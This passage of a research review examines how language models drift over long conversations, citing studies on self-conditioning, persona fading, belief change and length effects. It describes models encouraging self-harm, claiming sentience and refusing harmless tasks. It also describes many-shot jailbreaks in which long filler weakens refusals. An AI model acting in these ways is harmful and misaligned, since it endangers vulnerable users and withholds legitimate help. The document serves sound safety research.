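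In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, although it had not written that text. This is only one example, but it suggests that a model does not always distinguish its own replies from planted ones, even when the planted ones are nonsense.

An assistant's earlier replies can mislead even a separate model call meant to check them, which is further evidence that authorship may matter little. The tool against pollution in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) uses such a call to work out what the user wants before the assistant answers. When this analyser could read the assistant's earlier replies, results on two of three tasks were worse than with no intervention. Telling it to rely only on the user's stated requirements did not close the gap, so the researchers hid those replies from it.

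The tool could also rebuild the conversation from the user's requirements and the parts of the earlier work it judged correct. This raised the success rate from 15.8% to 64.4% on difficult programming tasks revealed in pieces. But removing all the assistant's turns reduced every model's success rate to zero on customer-service tasks that required using software, because those turns held the only record of what the software had returned. Clearing the context is therefore a poor general remedy, even when it contains harmful replies.

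Most of these errors involve content that a later reply reuses, such as a wrong fact or a piece of code. A reply acts as a demonstration when it makes the same kind of behaviour more likely on a new question. For example, a reply containing a false date acts as a demonstration if it makes the model more likely to get unrelated dates wrong, but not if the model merely repeats that date.

### Mistakes that lead to new mistakes

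*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) reports an experiment that separates the two. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

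"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested this with artificial histories containing different shares of wrong answers, measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Past mistakes made new ones more likely, as demonstrations would, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Increasing model size largely removed the length effect but not self-conditioning. The largest models without explicit reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, remained almost perfect after 100 correct turns but still got worse when the history contained errors.

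The wrong answers were planted, so the experiment shows how strongly a model responds to a given error rate, not how much its own errors would lower its accuracy. An accurate model makes few mistakes, and its correct answers may keep it accurate. Accuracy did fall over successive turns when models wrote their own histories, but the growing length of the conversation may also have contributed.

Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns weakened their influence.

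Reasoning does not seem to solve the problem in chats. The two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost about as badly as the other models. Their replies were also 33% longer, and longer replies tended to contain more unsupported assumptions. The difference probably lies in the tasks. A model can look up a number without consulting its previous answers, but a conversation about a divorce is more likely to require building on them, as when the user writes "make it shorter" or "what should I tell him, then?"

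### Conversations without a human

When two copies of a model talk to each other, the same model writes every message after the opening. If self-conditioning alone can make a conversation drift into unusual content, the effect should be easiest to see here.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports such an experiment, with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. When each model talked with a copy of itself, the conversations started out similar across models and gradually separated, until each model had its own typical region. On the researchers' measure, the distance from a model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread among its own endpoints. The pattern remained when the researchers stopped assigning sides in the debate, and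 selected conversations ended in similar places when repeated.

The paper also describes Anthropic's 2025 finding that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in symbols and very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a tone slightly more positive than its partner's, so a small bias grows with every turn.

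This steady movement in one direction does not refute the martingale argument. An ideal predictor can expect a conversation to change, as people expect a phone call to end in goodbyes, but its forecast of the ending should stay constant on average. If 90% of conversations end in the same way, the model should have given that ending a probability of about 90% at the start. The model's probabilities might imply this even though nobody would guess the ending from the opening message.

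The argument may also not apply, because each copy receives its partner's messages in the user's turns. If the model predicts human messages there but receives those of another enthusiastic assistant, they can push it consistently in one direction. A human user who mirrors the model's tone could have the same effect.

When the researchers paired different models, Claude Haiku changed relatively little and shifted its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. The direction of a conversation therefore depends on the other participant's messages as well as the model's own replies.

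## How behaviour changes over ordinary conversations

Different explanations of drift predict different patterns of change in a model's behaviour over a conversation. Researchers can check these predictions by measuring the behaviour at every turn.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Expected course of a long chat |
|---|---|
| Earlier replies act as demonstrations | Little visible change at first, then a fairly sudden switch |
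| Length alone does the damage | A steady decline, whatever the chat is about |
| Opposing influences balance | A change that levels off |
| The opening instructions lose their hold | A return to the model's default character |
| The model reacts to the latest message | No trend of its own, because behaviour follows the user's messages |

If demonstrations accumulate over a conversation, the model should switch suddenly to another character, because the probability of that character follows an S-shaped curve, at least when researchers plant the demonstrations. The log odds rise more steadily. The same change could therefore look sudden to someone who counts bad replies and gradual to someone who measures the model's internal activity. The change could also level off if good and bad turns balance. The shape of the curve can make some versions of the hypothesis unlikely, but it can't prove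 that demonstrations caused the change.

Most of the studies below report averages across chats, which make the shapes harder to recognise. Suppose ten chats each switch abruptly from good replies to bad ones, the first at turn 10, the next at turn 20, and so on up to turn 100. The average failure rate then climbs by ten percentage points every ten turns, even though no chat changed gradually.

### Movement along the Assistant Axis

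Some of the most detailed turn-by-turn measurements come from *The Assistant Axis*, which studied three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity while it answered 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and also while it answered as itself. Subtracting the average for the characters from the average for the default assistant gives a direction called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis measures how much it resembles the default assistant rather than someone else.

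To check that this direction affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activity along it. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models much less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Pushing the other way made them take on new identities more often. Qwen invented human life stories, and Llama and Gemma, when pushed hard, wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

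Three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each of the four subjects, the researchers invented five users with twenty topics each. People read all the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

The models drifted only slightly in coding and writing chats, but more in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This difference appeared with all three models and all three simulated users, so it probably doesn't come from one model's habits.

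The researchers tested whether distance from the assistant leads to harm by setting a model's position with a role instruction in the first turn, then asking one of 440 harmful questions in the second. Models that started further from the assistant end gave harmful answers more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Drift seems to make bad behaviour possible without determining what kind of character replaces the assistant.

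In one conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama, which answered cautiously at first but later claimed that it had never interacted with anyone like them. Its position on the axis fell slowly, and when the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. The researchers then replayed the same user messages while keeping the model's position on the axis above a set level. This time Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The fall along the axis therefore seems to contribute to the failure, though what caused it remains unexplained.

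### How much the latest message explains

To find out what moved the position of a model's replies, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages for each model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then tested how well each message predicted the position of the next reply and the change from the previous one, using R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. The latest message predicted the reply's position well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but hardly predicted the change, with an R² of 0.10.

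Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the assistant end. Four kinds of message moved them away: emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, demands that it describe its experiences, and requests for writing in a particular voice.

These results fit a model that reacts to the latest message better than one whose behaviour shifts by simple accumulation. If each exchange added to a running total, the newest message should predict the change well, because the change is what it just added, and the total less well, because the total also includes everything before it. The results show the reverse. Suppose someone writes twelve messages about a bereavement and then asks for a spreadsheet formula. A model that accumulates would still be far from the assistant end, while a model that reacts to the latest message would return to it at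 once.

A model that reacts only to the latest message, with no memory of earlier turns, would also explain the low figure for change. The change in its position depends on both the latest message and the one before it, and the prediction leaves out the earlier one. If the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position and the effects of successive messages correlate at 0.55, the latest message would explain only about 10% of the variation in change.

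Still, the results don't refute accumulation, because the latest message depends on the earlier conversation. Someone who tells a chatbot at turn 12 that nobody else understands them may do so because its replies had been unusually warm for eleven turns. Those replies would then have influenced the twelfth reply through the user. This would differ from in-context learning, in which the earlier replies act on the model directly.

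The latest message is also evidence of what kind of chat it belongs to. A message about hands that shake in a pottery class probably comes from a therapy-like conversation, which may already contain many similar turns. If drift built up quickly in such chats and slowly in coding chats, the latest message would predict a model's position fairly well without having caused it.

One of the paper's examples suggests that earlier messages have some effect on the model's behaviour. The researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. They then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After Qwen had answered enough of these, its position returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, on half of the attempts. The ordinary questions shouldn't have helped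 if only the latest message mattered, but the example doesn't show how Qwen would have answered the passport request before them.

Keeping the final message the same while changing the history would separate the two explanations. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), which interviews models as if they were therapy clients, has a suitable design. Across 200 sessions, it asked the same questions in the same order, either in one continuous conversation or in a new chat for each question. Huang and colleagues found that shortened histories worked well in the real chats they studied, which suggests that many ordinary messages depend little on distant turns. But they measured the quality of answers, and a model could write an equally good answer in a different character.

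### Beliefs after debate, reading and research

A model's opinions can also change during a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to do, then asked it again and measured the share of stated beliefs that changed. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied an opinion, and had another model judge which side the choice favoured.

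In the debates, two models from different companies argued opposite sides. The questions were moral dilemmas and requests that one model would accept and another refuse. In the reading task, a model received texts by or about conservative or progressive figures, cut off at 80,000 words. In the research task, the model searched for material on such figures itself. Each cell below gives the shift in stated beliefs, then the shift in actions.

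| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |

For GPT-5, the measured effect of debate was four times that of reading, but some of that difference may come from the questions. The reading and research tasks used 51 survey questions about politics, on which a model may have firmer views. For debate, the researchers chose questions on which models tend to disagree, which should make a change of mind more likely. Reading and research are easier to compare because they used the same questions, and research changed fewer stated beliefs than reading in all six models that did both.

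The smallest shifts may be partly due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. This could explain why about a tenth of GPT-5's actions changed after research while its stated beliefs barely changed.

Geng and colleagues had one model try to persuade another for up to ten rounds and measured how the second model changed over time. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed mostly in the early rounds and then stabilised, but their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Someone who only asked a model for its opinion might therefore conclude that it had stopped changing when its actions had not. When the models read texts instead, more text from conservative sources generally produced larger shifts, while progressive sources tended to have their effect early.

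An argument probably isn't a demonstration, because a demonstration is evidence about how this assistant behaves, while an argument is evidence about the subject under discussion. If a user gives a good reason to think a policy would fail, a model that changes its answer may simply be reasoning well. A newspaper article isn't a demonstration either, unless the model picks up its style or attitudes.

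But a debate can also contain demonstrations, because each time the model concedes a point, its reply becomes an example of an assistant conceding. A habit of conceding should carry over to a new topic, whereas arguments about abortion give a model no reason to change its mind about plastic bags. Geng and colleagues repeated the original question, so their results can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the concessions. An experimenter could try to separate them by asking about something unrelated after the debate, or by replacing the opponent's arguments with poor ones while keeping the model's concessions.

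*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* gives some evidence that models develop a general habit as they debate each other. Between the first few turns and turns 18 to 20, the agreement score rose from 0.279 to 0.688 and the rebuttal score fell from 0.157 to 0.061. The models also became more positive and hedged less. Good arguments might explain the increased agreement, but they don't obviously explain the more positive tone. A shift in tone across many topics is closer to what we would expect if earlier turns acted as demonstrations. It could also come from a trained tendency to agree, which each model's partner shared.

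### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* (2025) that drift usually settles at a stable level. They compared several models with GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and a statement of the original goal. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to possible next tokens and is zero when those probabilities are identical.

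In one experiment, a model had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Over eight turns, the user made increasingly contradictory requests, such as asking for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. The divergence fluctuated, with no lasting increase. The other experiment used simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights, in which the tested models played the customer. Their divergence also stayed within a fairly narrow range. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

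The researchers explain the stability as a balance. Random variation pushes the model away from its goal, and a restoring force pulls it back. To test this, they fitted a straight line to the change from each turn to the next:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall after a high value. They take the equilibrium to be −a/b, the divergence at which the average change is zero. In the rewriting task without reminders, b was −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B.

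A negative slope can also arise without a restoring force. Suppose the divergence at each turn is a random number with an average of 15, unrelated to the turn before. After a value of 20, the next value will on average be 5 lower, and after a value of 10, it will on average be 5 higher. The slope is then −1 and the estimated equilibrium is 15, although nothing pulls the model back. Slopes of −0.96 and −1.05 are close to what pure noise would give. An eight-turn conversation also provides only seven changes, which are very few to fit a line to.

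The flat result is still evidence against a steep, steady climb in these tasks. It is consistent with a model that reacts mainly to the latest message, or with opposing influences that cancel out. Because the conversations were short, it can't rule out a later switch in behaviour. The comparison could also miss some drift, because GPT-4.1 received the same history as the other models. If that history moved GPT-4.1 and another model in the same direction, the difference between them might not grow.

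### Characters that fade

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Personas?* that a character becomes less stable the longer a model plays it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model's own replies acted as demonstrations. They instructed seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to play eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The conversations ran for more than 100 turns, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, and the models wrote all their own replies.

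The researchers used two kinds of conversation. In one, the user interviewed the character, asking questions such as what its favourite book was. In the other, the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe, using messages that real people had sent to chatbots. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers asked separate test questions so they could compare answers to the same question after histories of different lengths.

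The models played their characters less faithfully as both kinds of conversation went on. They gave less accurate answers about their characters' backgrounds, kept less to their characters' style of speech and referred to themselves as language models more often. Their scores on a personality test moved towards the same models' scores without a character. The decline was greater when the user asked for practical help, even after the researchers allowed for differences in length. Larger models stayed in character better, but not completely.

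The user's messages came from a fixed list, so they did not depend on the model's replies. This avoids a problem in *The Assistant Axis*, where the model's earlier replies could influence its later ones by changing the user's latest message.

The results fit the demonstration hypothesis in one respect. A recipe shows less of Lestat's character than an interview answer does, so replies to practical requests would demonstrate the default assistant and could weaken the character further. But the character also faded in the interviews, where nearly every early reply was in character. Perhaps the opening instruction lost influence faster than the replies gained it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the character description, so the model returns to its trained habits.

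This return to default made the models safer. With no earlier conversation, Gemma 3 27B answered in Lestat's voice when asked about the most painful way to kill someone. After 102 turns, it refused. Across models and characters, refusals of unsafe requests rose towards the level of the default assistant. In the interview conversations, refusals of harmless requests rose too. This is the reverse of a late-session failure, but the same process could make a model less safe if its opening instruction is safer than its default behaviour. For example, if a model discusses drug doses by default and a company tells it never to do so, it would become less safe as the instruction lost influence.

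Values given by instruction can also fade. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied ten-turn conversations about choices between two acceptable values, such as independence and security. The simulated user and the assistant each received either an instruction to argue for one of the values or no instruction. After every turn, the researchers applied a trained probe, a simple formula that estimates which values a model's reply expresses from its internal activity. They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

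All three models leaned towards independence over security, and towards concern for others over power, though in some cases the second preference was slight. When the user and the assistant favoured opposite values, the side that matched the model's own preference had more influence on average in 39 of 48 comparisons. Whether that side was the user or the assistant made little difference.

Scores changed a lot within conversations, which the average did not show. In one condition, the researchers told Qwen to favour independence while the user argued for security. Qwen scored 2.10 in the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Llama 3.1 70B declined more slowly, from 1.13 to 0.40, while the 8B model barely changed. Qwen's score fell within one turn, which is much too fast for gradual accumulation. The researchers wrote the first user message and the simulated user wrote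 the rest, so this change may explain part of the fall.

When its instructions and the user both favoured power, Llama 3.1 8B moved towards power for three or four turns, then turned back, and by turn 7 it had returned to its default preference for concern for others. This result is more surprising because the accumulated evidence should have strengthened the shift towards power.

These measurements are less direct than counting replies. The probe was only moderately accurate, and nobody checked its scores for these conversations against human judgement. Each score is also the difference between two values, so a decline could mean that the first fell or the second rose.

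### Is there a scaling curve for unplanned context?

Nobody appears to have fitted a power law, or a similar curve, to conversations that people held for their own purposes. Two recent studies come close. Both use chats from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which collected 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, so these conversations contain far more examples of that behaviour than most chats do.

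*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of these conversations to newer models. Each test gave a model the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and asked for the next reply. The main tests used stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 of the users. A further experiment put more of the original conversation before the same stretches. Adding 350 messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm, after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, from 30.0% to 41.1%.

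The increase is serious but slow. The odds of failure rose by a factor of about 1.6, or 0.49 in log odds. Averaged over the roughly 175 extra turns, that is less than 0.003 per turn, compared with 1.4 for the sarcastic remark in the earlier invented example. Even in conversations that had already gone badly wrong, a typical distant turn seems to have carried very little evidence. However, a few turns may have contributed most of the effect, and the estimate excludes the influence of the 20 most recent messages, which were present in both conditions.

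The researchers also tried to separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of earlier bad replies. After adjusting for how often earlier replies showed the same kind of behaviour, they found that 100 extra messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building behaviour, such as romantic talk, by about 6. Attempts to discourage harm fell by about 4 points. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or the encouragement of harm. If earlier replies mattered only as examples of the same behaviour, extra messages should have had little effect after this adjustment. The remaining effect could come from length itself, from the user's messages, or from related behaviours that the adjustment did not cover.

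Only long conversations had 350 earlier messages, so the stretches tested at that depth may differ from the others. The model that scored the replies also saw the preceding messages, which could have affected its scores. The average change per 100 messages also doesn't show whether the effect is levelling off or speeding up. A fitted curve would show this, but other researchers can't yet fit one to the extended conversations because Moore and colleagues could not reliably remove personal details from them and did not release them.

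In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) analysed 207,443 original chatbot turns, without running a model again, to find what predicted an undesirable reply. The share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation was a strong predictor, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable user message just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length had an odds ratio of 1.04, which was indistinguishable from no effect.

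Johnson and Huo take this as support for their theory that a conversation is a contest between desirable and undesirable content, and as evidence against explanations based on length or the latest message alone. The demonstration hypothesis would predict that earlier content matters, but the data are correlational. Suppose 60% of the replies are bad in one chat and 5% in another, because one user wants a mystical companion and the other wants help with homework. The share of earlier bad replies would then predict whether the next one is bad, even if no reply influenced another.

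They also found that undesirable replies clustered within conversations more than chance would explain. Lasting differences between conversations can't account for this, because the comparison shuffled replies only within each conversation. But the correlation between neighbouring replies was only 0.09, and a change of subject could produce it. For example, if a user moved from romantic role-play to tax questions, the undesirable replies might cluster in the role-play.

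The lack of an effect of length is evidence against simple accumulation. Under the Bayesian formula, a conversation with 60% bad replies should move the model further towards the bad character the longer it lasts, because the surplus of bad replies keeps growing. If only the share of bad replies matters, the model seems to be responding more to the general tone of the conversation. However, more turns should also make a conversation with mostly good replies safer, so the two effects could cancel out in an average. Estimating the effect of length separately for mostly good and mostly bad conversations would show whether they do.

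### Simulated and real users

The studies differ most in where the user's messages came from.

| Study | User's side | Length | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Assistant Axis* | A model that responds to the assistant | Up to 15 turns | Away from the default in some subjects |
| Geng and colleagues (persuasion) | A model trying to persuade | Up to 10 rounds | Early change in beliefs, later change in actions |
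| Dongre and colleagues (rewriting) | Increasingly contradictory requests | 8 turns | Roughly level |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | A fixed list of questions | Over 100 turns | Return to the default |
| Liscio and colleagues | A model that may favour one value | 10 turns | Often an early effect that fades |
| Moore and colleagues | Real messages, replayed | Up to 350 extra messages | More of several harmful behaviours |

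Models moved away from their defaults mainly when the user responded to the assistant or tried to persuade it. When the questions came from a fixed list, the models went back to their defaults, even after 100 turns. This suggests that the user's reactions sustain drift, but the comparison is imperfect because the fixed-list study measured the loss of an assigned character, while *The Assistant Axis* measured the loss of the default one.

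With simulated users, researchers can hold the same conversation with several models, repeat it, and avoid exposing vulnerable people to harmful replies. But a model playing a grieving user may stay on the subject for all fifteen turns, whereas a person might change it. This consistency probably makes drift easier to produce. Real people could also be more persuasive or more distressed than a model's imitation of them, which would make drift harder to produce with simulated users.

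A simulated user can also drift. In Dongre and colleagues' customer-service experiment, the models playing customers scored only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for keeping to their assigned profile and goals. Those models were older and mostly small, and *The Assistant Axis* used much more capable ones. Still, when two models talk, some of the assistant's drift may begin with the simulated user. *The Assistant Axis* reduces this risk by using three different models as users, and says that a study with human users would help to confirm the drift.

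Real transcripts have a different weakness, selection bias. Moore and colleagues chose conversations in which a chatbot had behaved badly. Of the original replies, most of which came from GPT-4o, 86.2% showed delusional behaviour on their measure. When they gave GPT-4o the same histories, 50.3% of its new replies did. They had expected a fall, since they had picked the worst replies and a second attempt was likely to be better. Transcripts of failures therefore show that these conversations can lead to those replies, but exaggerate how often they would.

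Replaying a transcript also prevents the user from responding to the new model. If the new model had gently disagreed at turn 3, the user might never have written the message at turn 40. The test shows how the new model would continue a conversation that had already gone wrong, but gives little evidence of whether the conversation would have gone wrong with that model from the start.

Donated chat histories that nobody selected for harm would avoid much of this bias. Researchers could take final messages that make sense on their own, put 0, 10, 50 or 200 of the real preceding turns before each, and sample many replies at every length. They could also replace the assistant's earlier replies with neutral ones of equal length to measure how much of any change came from those replies. The results would provide a plot of failure rate against number of turns, which is still missing for ordinary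 conversation.

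## What length does without demonstrations

A model could fail more often as a conversation grows even if it learned nothing from its earlier replies, because every turn adds text for it to process. To measure this length effect, researchers fill the context with irrelevant text, called filler or padding, then ask the same question they would ask in a new chat.

### Separating length from content

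Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a request badly 2% of the time in a new chat, 12% of the time at the end of a long one, and 9% of the time after filler of the same length. Length then accounts for seven of the ten extra percentage points, and content for three. Without the filler control, a researcher might attribute all ten to what the model learned from the conversation. This split assumes that the two effects add up, but they may not, because a bad example could have more effect in a long context than in a short one.

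The filler condition matters because neutral text can change behaviour too. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether persuasive messages on an unrelated subject changed how AI agents later carried out web tasks. Neutral messages of the same length also changed the agents' behaviour substantially. If the study had compared persuasion only with no message, readers could have mistaken this general sensitivity to added text for an effect of persuasion.

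Neutral filler is hard to find. Users don't normally send long stretches of blank space or random words, and a model may react to the strangeness. Ordinary prose may contain something relevant to the question. A series of harmless questions and answers looks most like a chat, but it also demonstrates an assistant that answers every question, which is a problem if the experiment tests whether the model will refuse the next one. The repeated "Acknowledged" that Li and colleagues used in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* keeps the turns of the conversation, but it shows an assistant that never helps. A length effect is therefore more convincing if several kinds of filler produce it.

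### Refusals after harmless or meaningless text

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of filler on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They began with many-shot jailbreaking, then replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, a single example repeated hundreds of times, ordinary prose, or lorem ipsum (meaningless Latin-like placeholder text). Every prompt ended with one of 50 clearly harmful requests.

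In the Llama models, harmless examples weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones did. Repeating one example was more effective than using many different harmful ones, and meaningless text was about as effective or more so. The researchers also filled the same context length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of tokens, not the number of examples.

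Adding shots normally adds length too, so length could explain some of the evidence for the power law, but it can't explain all of it. The amount of text does not determine which character a model adopts, and in the personality experiments, models answered as a psychopath after a psychopath's answers and as a narcissist after a narcissist's.

Kim and colleagues also opened the filler prompts with a malicious instruction they call "Secret Role", because it showed the changes in vulnerability most clearly. When they used a safe instruction with harmful examples, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The filler experiments therefore show that a long context can help a hostile instruction succeed, not that it can make a model misbehave in a friendly chat. This may be why Ackerman and Panickssery found no truly inappropriate replies when they gave Llama 3.1 8B long harmless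 histories, although their contexts were also much shorter.

The attacks also did not grow steadily stronger with length. With question-and-answer examples, success typically peaked early, at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell and rose again near the 128,000-token limit. With ordinary prose, the early peak usually came between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. A thousand tokens is less than one average exchange in the ShareChat data, so the early question-and-answer peak has little to do with long conversations. The late rise is more relevant, but an ordinary chat would need about 100 exchanges to reach that length.

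Training seems to affect how a model responds to a long context. Before instruction training, harmful examples weakened Llama 3.1 8B's defences and harmless ones did not, as in-context learning would predict. After instruction training, harmful examples weakened its defences less, but harmless ones weakened them more. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, which could explain the improvement against harmful examples. The greater effect of harmless examples is less clear. The model may have learned to be careful after text that looks like an attack, but not after other long contexts.

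### Refusal rates that move in opposite directions

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are models that use software tools to complete a task in several steps. The researchers used simulated tools and 44 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless tasks for comparison. The table shows how refusals of harmful tasks changed as the researchers added random tokens.

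| Model | Refusals without padding | Change as padding grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | Rose to about 40% at 200,000 tokens, but lower again at 800,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | Fell to between 10% and 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Low | Fell slightly, then jumped near its limit of 128,000 tokens |
| GPT-5 | Very high | No decrease up to 150,000 tokens |

The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects two inconsistent figures in the paper, both of them large falls. The rate falls to about 10% according to the abstract, but it halves according to the results section, which would make it about 40%.

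If models learn from demonstrations, they should refuse more when the earlier replies in a context are refusals and less when those replies are harmful answers. Random tokens demonstrate neither, yet they made one model refuse much more and another much less. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate even rose at some lengths and fell at others. If chatbots from several companies all become more flattering in long conversations, length alone is therefore a poor explanation, because there is no obvious reason for it to change them all in the same way. It could still explain a consistent failure in one model.

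The refusal rate can change without a change in safety. As GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful tasks, its score on harmless ones fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens, but its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, so it was largely unable to do either kind. That inability is less reassuring in a chat, where a harmful answer may take only a sentence and needs no series of tool calls.

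The text was also arranged differently from a chat. In the tests reported in the table, the padding came after the task, whereas the latest request in a conversation comes last. When the researchers put the padding first, to imitate past interactions, the performance of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast declined more slowly. This comparison measured how well the models completed harmful tasks, so it doesn't show whether their refusals also changed more slowly.

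How much scores fell at a given length also depended partly on the kind of padding, even though none of it showed an assistant misbehaving. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, then with factual text on the task's subject, then with random tokens, and lowest with a list of other tasks it had to ignore.

### Correct answers in long contexts

Length could also cause a late-session failure by making a model less capable. For example, the model might still be able to find an early message about suicidal thoughts but no longer connect it to a later question about medication. It may then give a dangerous answer even if it is no more likely to comply with requests it recognizes as harmful.

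Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found a similar gap between finding information and using it. They placed essays between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With 30,000 tokens in between, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Much of the decline across their tasks came within the first 7,000 tokens, or about six exchanges at ShareChat's rate.

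Blank space also lowered the scores. When the researchers put 30,000 tokens of it before the whole problem, where earlier conversation would be, accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B. Larger commercial models generally lost less accuracy, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on a simple addition task at any length. However, one Claude model's score on multiple-choice questions fell by 67.6 points.

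To remove distraction entirely, Du and colleagues masked the filler in the two smaller models. A masked token still takes up a position, but the model cannot draw information from it. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy was still at least 7.9 points lower on every task, and they concluded that length alone hurts performance.

Liu (2026) disputes this conclusion in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. In the main experiment, a model had to find a four-digit code in a long text. Qwen2.5 1.5B still got 96% to 100% of the codes right with up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. When Liu masked the random numbers, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points. Masking leaves a long gap between positions that the model would never have encountered in training, so the gap may lower accuracy even when ordinary text of the same length would not.

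Blank space also lowers scores more than neutral text does. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked, and 36.0% with blank space. Much of the apparent effect of length in earlier experiments may therefore come from unusual filler.

Contradictions lowered accuracy far more than neutral text did. Liu added statements that gave a different code for the same item. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models tested were right 97% to 100% of the time without such a statement and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one. Ordinary conversations contain contradictions of this kind. If someone planning a wedding changes the date three times and the model gives the wrong date at turn 60, the cause may be the old dates rather than the length of the chat.

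However, Liu's main task required only finding a fact, and the models tested on it had at most 3 billion parameters. The objection to masking does not apply to Du and colleagues' essays, which were visible, natural text, but the essays could have distracted the models. Length may still make reasoning harder, especially for small models.

An experiment closer to a chat found that longer conversations can even help. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or at the end of conversations of 6 to 21 turns. In one version, where the earlier turns were only procedural confirmations unrelated to the question, correct answers became more likely relative to wrong ones in all three models as the conversations grew longer.

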